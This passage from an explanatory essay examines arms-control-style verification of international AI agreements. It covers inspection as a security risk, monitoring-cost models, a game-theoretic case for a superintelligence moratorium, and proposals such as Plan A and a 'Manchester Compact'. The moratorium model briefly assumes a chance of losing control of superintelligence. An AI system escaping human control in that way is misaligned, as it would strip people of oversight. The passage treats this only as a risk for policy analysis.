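Patell and Guest don't think reassurance has to be perfect. Rivals may doubt that AI can bring overwhelming power, that the United States will get there first, or that it would want to dominate them. Given these doubts, modest evidence of restraint could be enough to stop them from doing something drastic. They may also need reassurance only until they catch up.

### When inspection is itself a threat

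More inspection can make an agreement less attractive, even if the inspection is free. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is rare because the transparency needed to verify compliance can threaten a country's security. An inspector who can confirm that a country lacks one weapon may also learn where its other weapons are and how to destroy them.

This problem is severe for AI because the code and security details that inspectors need could also help a rival or a thief. B's government might also worry that an attacker could use a list of its data centres to choose targets.

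Gan's monitoring cost, η, counts only resources and leaves out the security risk from monitoring. By a rough calculation, that risk could prevent an agreement. With a 12-month window, the agreement can start only if η is at most 47, and resources alone account for 27. If the security risk from each unit of monitoring is as bad as a further cost of more than 20, about three quarters of the resource cost, the countries won't sign.

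This favours inspections that check a narrow fact, such as whether a system is connected to the internet, over those that reveal how it works. It also weakens the case for adding monitoring when there is less time to respond, because each extra inspection may give away more.

### Why states might still choose a moratorium

In the cases so far, each side wants to cheat even if it trusts the other. In May 2026 Roussel and colleagues argued that self-interest could instead lead states to a moratorium on superintelligence. In their model, each state either races, accepting a 15% chance of losing control if it wins, or pauses for maximum safety. They set the benefit of winning safely at 1 and measure the harm from an uncontrolled superintelligence relative to that.

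When two states are evenly matched, the winner takes everything, and there is little technological uncertainty, the formulas give two cutoffs for how each state rates the harm, about 1.6 and 8.9. If both states rate it below the lower cutoff, both race. Between the cutoffs, each prefers to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races. Above the higher cutoff, each pauses whatever the other does. If the loser keeps 30% of the benefit, the cutoffs fall to about 0.8 and 5.9.

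A state that is ahead may pause from a position of strength while the state behind it still sees a chance to overtake. Roussel and colleagues call this case "subversion". The leader would then see reason to regret its restraint.

The middle range matters most for verification. In that range, secretly advancing while the other side pauses is worth less than mutual restraint, so T is below C and nobody needs deterring. Each side only needs to believe that the other has paused. Negotiators would therefore benefit from knowing how bad each government thinks a loss of control would be before they decide how much monitoring to require.

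It doesn't seem unreasonable to rate human extinction as more than 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. But that cutoff depends on the 15% risk. It rises to about 2.9 if states put the risk at 5%, and a government that thinks its own system is perfectly safe has no reason to pause on these grounds. Roussel and colleagues cite open letters, opinion polls and new government institutes, which show that concern is growing but not how much power a government would give up to avoid the danger.

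The AI Futures Project's Plan A is a detailed proposal for such an agreement. As Gan describes it, the United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, pause in 2035 when AI reached the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. The pause would be more than three times as long as the 18.9-month pause in Gan's main example. The two aren't directly comparable, because Gan's pause begins with less capable AI, but Plan A would probably need monitoring that becomes cheaper or faster over time.

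In November 2026 the UK Prime Minister's Office said that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a looser agreement, a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Disclosure and independent checks could help reassure rivals. To deter a government that wanted to cheat, the countries would also have to agree on what they would do if a country failed a check.
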